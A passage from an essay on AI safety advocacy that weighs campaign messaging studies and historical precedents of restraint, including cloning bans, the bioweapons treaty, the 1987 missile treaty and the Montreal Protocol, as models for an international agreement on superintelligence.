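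Campaign professionals recommend starting with problems in people's daily lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, though they work in advocacy and campaigning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from focus groups that summer. The firm found that conservatives and liberals both responded to a story that began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face incident, and only then turned to catastrophe.

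That may be good advice for winning support for safety rules, but it leaves little room to discuss the race. A voter who wants to protect children from chatbots may support liability for AI companies without considering an agreement with China.

### Earlier cases of restraint

Campaigners also answer fatalism with past examples of restraint. The notes to the 2023 pause letter cited human cloning, and Harris cites edited embryos, nuclear testing and the ozone layer. These cases disprove the claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about a technology that governments think could decide who dominates the world.

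**Cloning and edited embryos.** Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. Many countries banned the practice without waiting for a worldwide treaty, much as Tegmark expects them to do with AGI. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Harris goes too far when he says the United States and China "coordinated" on this, since each mostly applied its own rules. The larger difference from AI is that cloning people gives a country no power over its rivals, and there was never much money in it.

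**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American program to develop these weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and an international ban followed in 1972. This is the best precedent for one country stopping before the others agree to. But the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing, so the case is also a warning about verification. The United States could tolerate the risk of being cheated because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that gave up superintelligence might not have an equivalent deterrent.

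Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Bitter rivals can therefore accept intrusive checks, though critics of an AI treaty often doubt it. But a missile is much easier to recognize than a forbidden training run. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have won a war by hiding a few missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

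Harris sees another difference from nuclear war, which everyone wants to avoid. He says some company heads half accept the end of humanity. If he is right, an agreement on AI would have to bind people who don't fear that outcome.

**The ozone layer.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. Its members regulated their own companies and also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Aguirre's proposal to close markets to unsafe companies would create a similar incentive. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that someone was still releasing a banned chemical. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The atmosphere could withstand a few years of cheating, but people might not have that long to respond to an AI system they could not control.

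Manufacturers could also sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, so they kept their customers. Tool AI would have to be the substitute under an agreement on superintelligence, and investors who are paying for AGI may consider it a poor one.

Steven Bartlett, who hosts The Diary of a CEO, responded to the ozone example by pointing to climate change. Countries have understood that danger for decades, he said, but the economic incentives to carry on have been too strong. As with climate change, a lot of money is at stake in AI, but few companies make the product, which is closer to the ozone case.
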